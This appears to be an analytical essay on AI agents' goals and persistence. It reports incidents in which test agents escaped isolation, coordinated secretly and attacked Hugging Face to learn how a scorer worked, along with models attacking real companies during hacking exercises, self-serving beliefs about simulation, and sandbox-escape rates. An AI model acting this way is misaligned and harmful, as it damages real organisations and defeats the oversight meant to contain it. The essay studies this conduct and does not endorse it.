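The exact horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. So we can be more confident that horizons are growing fast than that any model's horizon is 27 hours.

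*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* provides some direct evidence that recovery matters. It describes small tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on a simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. Soares would expect this, but the result is preliminary, and the correlation could also be explained by better models tending to do better at everything.

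Models do less well on tasks that require judgement and can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

A model with a stable goal of doing good work would pursue it whether or not a computer could mark the result. But it would still fail if it couldn't tell good work from bad, and the poor scoring of arguments suggests this is part of the problem. Habits from training may also contribute, since developers can most easily reward persistence on tasks a computer can mark.

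### What happened at Hugging Face

In his 2026 comment under Shah's essay, Yudkowsky cited an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. He thought AI agents were able to break into its systems because training had removed circular preferences that would have made them too incoherent to do it.

OpenAI was using the agents to test how well its models could hack. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some that got stuck found unauthorised ways to reach the internet and leave messages for each other.

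OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July 2026, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

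Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the secret codes without breaking into the software. But they had read about the test online and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the codes. So they spent days trying to make their answers look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so this effort did not raise their scores.

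A goal of passing the test explains much of this behaviour. If a pass is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, an agent should keep trying while it has any chance of passing, even after finding the code if it expects the scorer to reject it. If the goal were only to find the code, the agents should have stopped on the first day. OpenAI now plans to reward agents in training for recognising a broken task and stopping. If stopping were worth half as much as passing, the same agent should stop when its chance of passing fell below 50 per cent.

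However, someone who knew this goal in advance would still have predicted the wrong result, because the agents were mistaken about the scorer. The medical AI that misjudged a drug's effects had the same problem. An outside observer can also easily infer a slightly different goal. The news site The Decoder reported that, according to Hugging Face's own analysis, the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that learning about the scorer mattered more to the agents.

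Some agents also volunteered for experiments that might help the others but would probably make them fail their own test, which doesn't fit a goal of passing it. Some of these agents expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose, but others were taking a real risk. A goal of getting the whole group to pass could fit this behaviour, but we would be choosing that goal after seeing what the agents did. OpenAI attributes the messages to a habit of cooperating that the models learned in other training tasks and carried over to tasks where they were supposed to work alone. The same habit might explain the volunteering.

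Other evidence also points to training. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system's limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced these attempts. Looking for a way to cheat when stuck is a habit, but it is general enough to produce new routes around new obstacles, so it would be hard to distinguish from a goal using only a record of the agents' behaviour.

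A misread instruction is a weaker explanation here, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task. Even so, over 90 per cent of those active on the board at the time quickly joined in. A few refused. One agent had doubts and stopped, then carried on when another agent with no authority over it told it to go ahead.

The agents' instructions still made a large difference. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the infrastructure around it during the same kind of test. Using ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. So whatever the agents were pursuing, the same model might not pursue it by the same means in another setting.

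The incident supports Yudkowsky's view that trained agents can work toward a result over many steps. It is weaker evidence that they have consistent preferences, because the agents often got in each other's way and some wrote that they had drifted from their original task.

### Confined to the exercise

Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems, although each model worked alone. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents covering seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. All happened during hacking exercises in which the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

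It found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight. They persisted only within a task, as Soares's critics had said was possible, but still harmed real organisations, for reasons that differed from model to model.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A misread instruction is probably the best explanation for the attack.

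Modelling an agent as steering the world toward preferred states doesn't work for Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the evidence clearer, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

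This is an odd pattern for an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose finishing the exercise gains the agent g utility, doing real harm loses it h, and the environment is real with probability p. The agent should continue as long as g is greater than p × h. It would continue at p = 0.9 but stop at p = 1 only if g were between 0.9h and h, which would be quite a coincidence. A rule such as "stop if this is definitely real" fits the behaviour better.

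Anthropic's explanation is that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the transcript, they were much more likely to recognise it as coming from a real system. If this is right, it is a further difficulty for the steering model, because expected utility theory keeps an agent's probabilities separate from its utilities. If what the agent wants affects what it believes, we can't assume it will keep the same beliefs in a situation where it has more to gain.

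Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar experience when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

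### Leaving the sandbox

In hacking exercises, a model is told to break into things, so they may be a poor guide to ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes milder cases, such as Claude getting around a restriction on paid data, but it doesn't show how often to expect them, which would require a test with many trials.

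O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in a sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach. They weakened each sandbox and put something useful for the task, such as a file, outside it. The instructions sometimes stressed urgency but never gave the model permission to leave. The test had more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of sandbox.

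The relevant counts are how often a model reaches outside, how often it uses what it finds, and how often that use lacks reasonable authorisation. The figures for unauthorised use come from *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test.

| Model | Used something outside without authorisation |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude 5.5 models (including Opus 5.5) and Mythos 5.2 | 0.6–1.6% |

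*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that the newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. When they reached outside, they rarely made unauthorised use of what was there.

Unauthorised use fell by more than 90 per cent. If finishing the task were these models' only goal, a more capable one should use whatever helps at least as often as a weaker one. We can keep the steering model by adding a penalty for crossing a boundary, like the one that kept the factory AI from interfering with its switch. But this penalty is closer to Byrnes's preferences about what happens along the way than to a preference about how the world ends up after the task, since the finished work may look the same whether or not the model crosses the boundary.

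O'Rahilly and Kaviani aren't certain why the newer models do better, but think training them to respect boundaries probably helped. Alternatively, the newer models may behave well because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that this awareness had affected Mythos 5.2's choices in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Although the figures for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were almost equal, Mythos 5.1's rate of unauthorised use was more than seven times as high. Unless the sandbox test was much easier for Opus 5.5 to recognise, awareness probably doesn't explain most of the fall in unauthorised use.

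Unclear instructions explain much of why models reached outside the sandbox. When the researchers described the sandbox and its rules, and told the models to stop and report if they lacked permission, the models reached outside it 68 to 96 per cent less often. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2 per cent or less. A model that put finishing the task above everything else would have had little reason to change its behaviour, unless it expected someone to catch it.

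The fall in unauthorised use therefore suggests that developers can change how far an agent will go for its task without making it less capable. It doesn't show how the agent would behave if it had more to gain. Siren's tasks were routine, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. Researchers could test this by running the same scenarios with tasks that become progressively harder to finish inside the sandbox. If the newer models are following a rule, they should leave the useful item alone every time, but if they are weighing the drawbacks of using it against the value of finishing, they should start to use it once the permitted routes run out.
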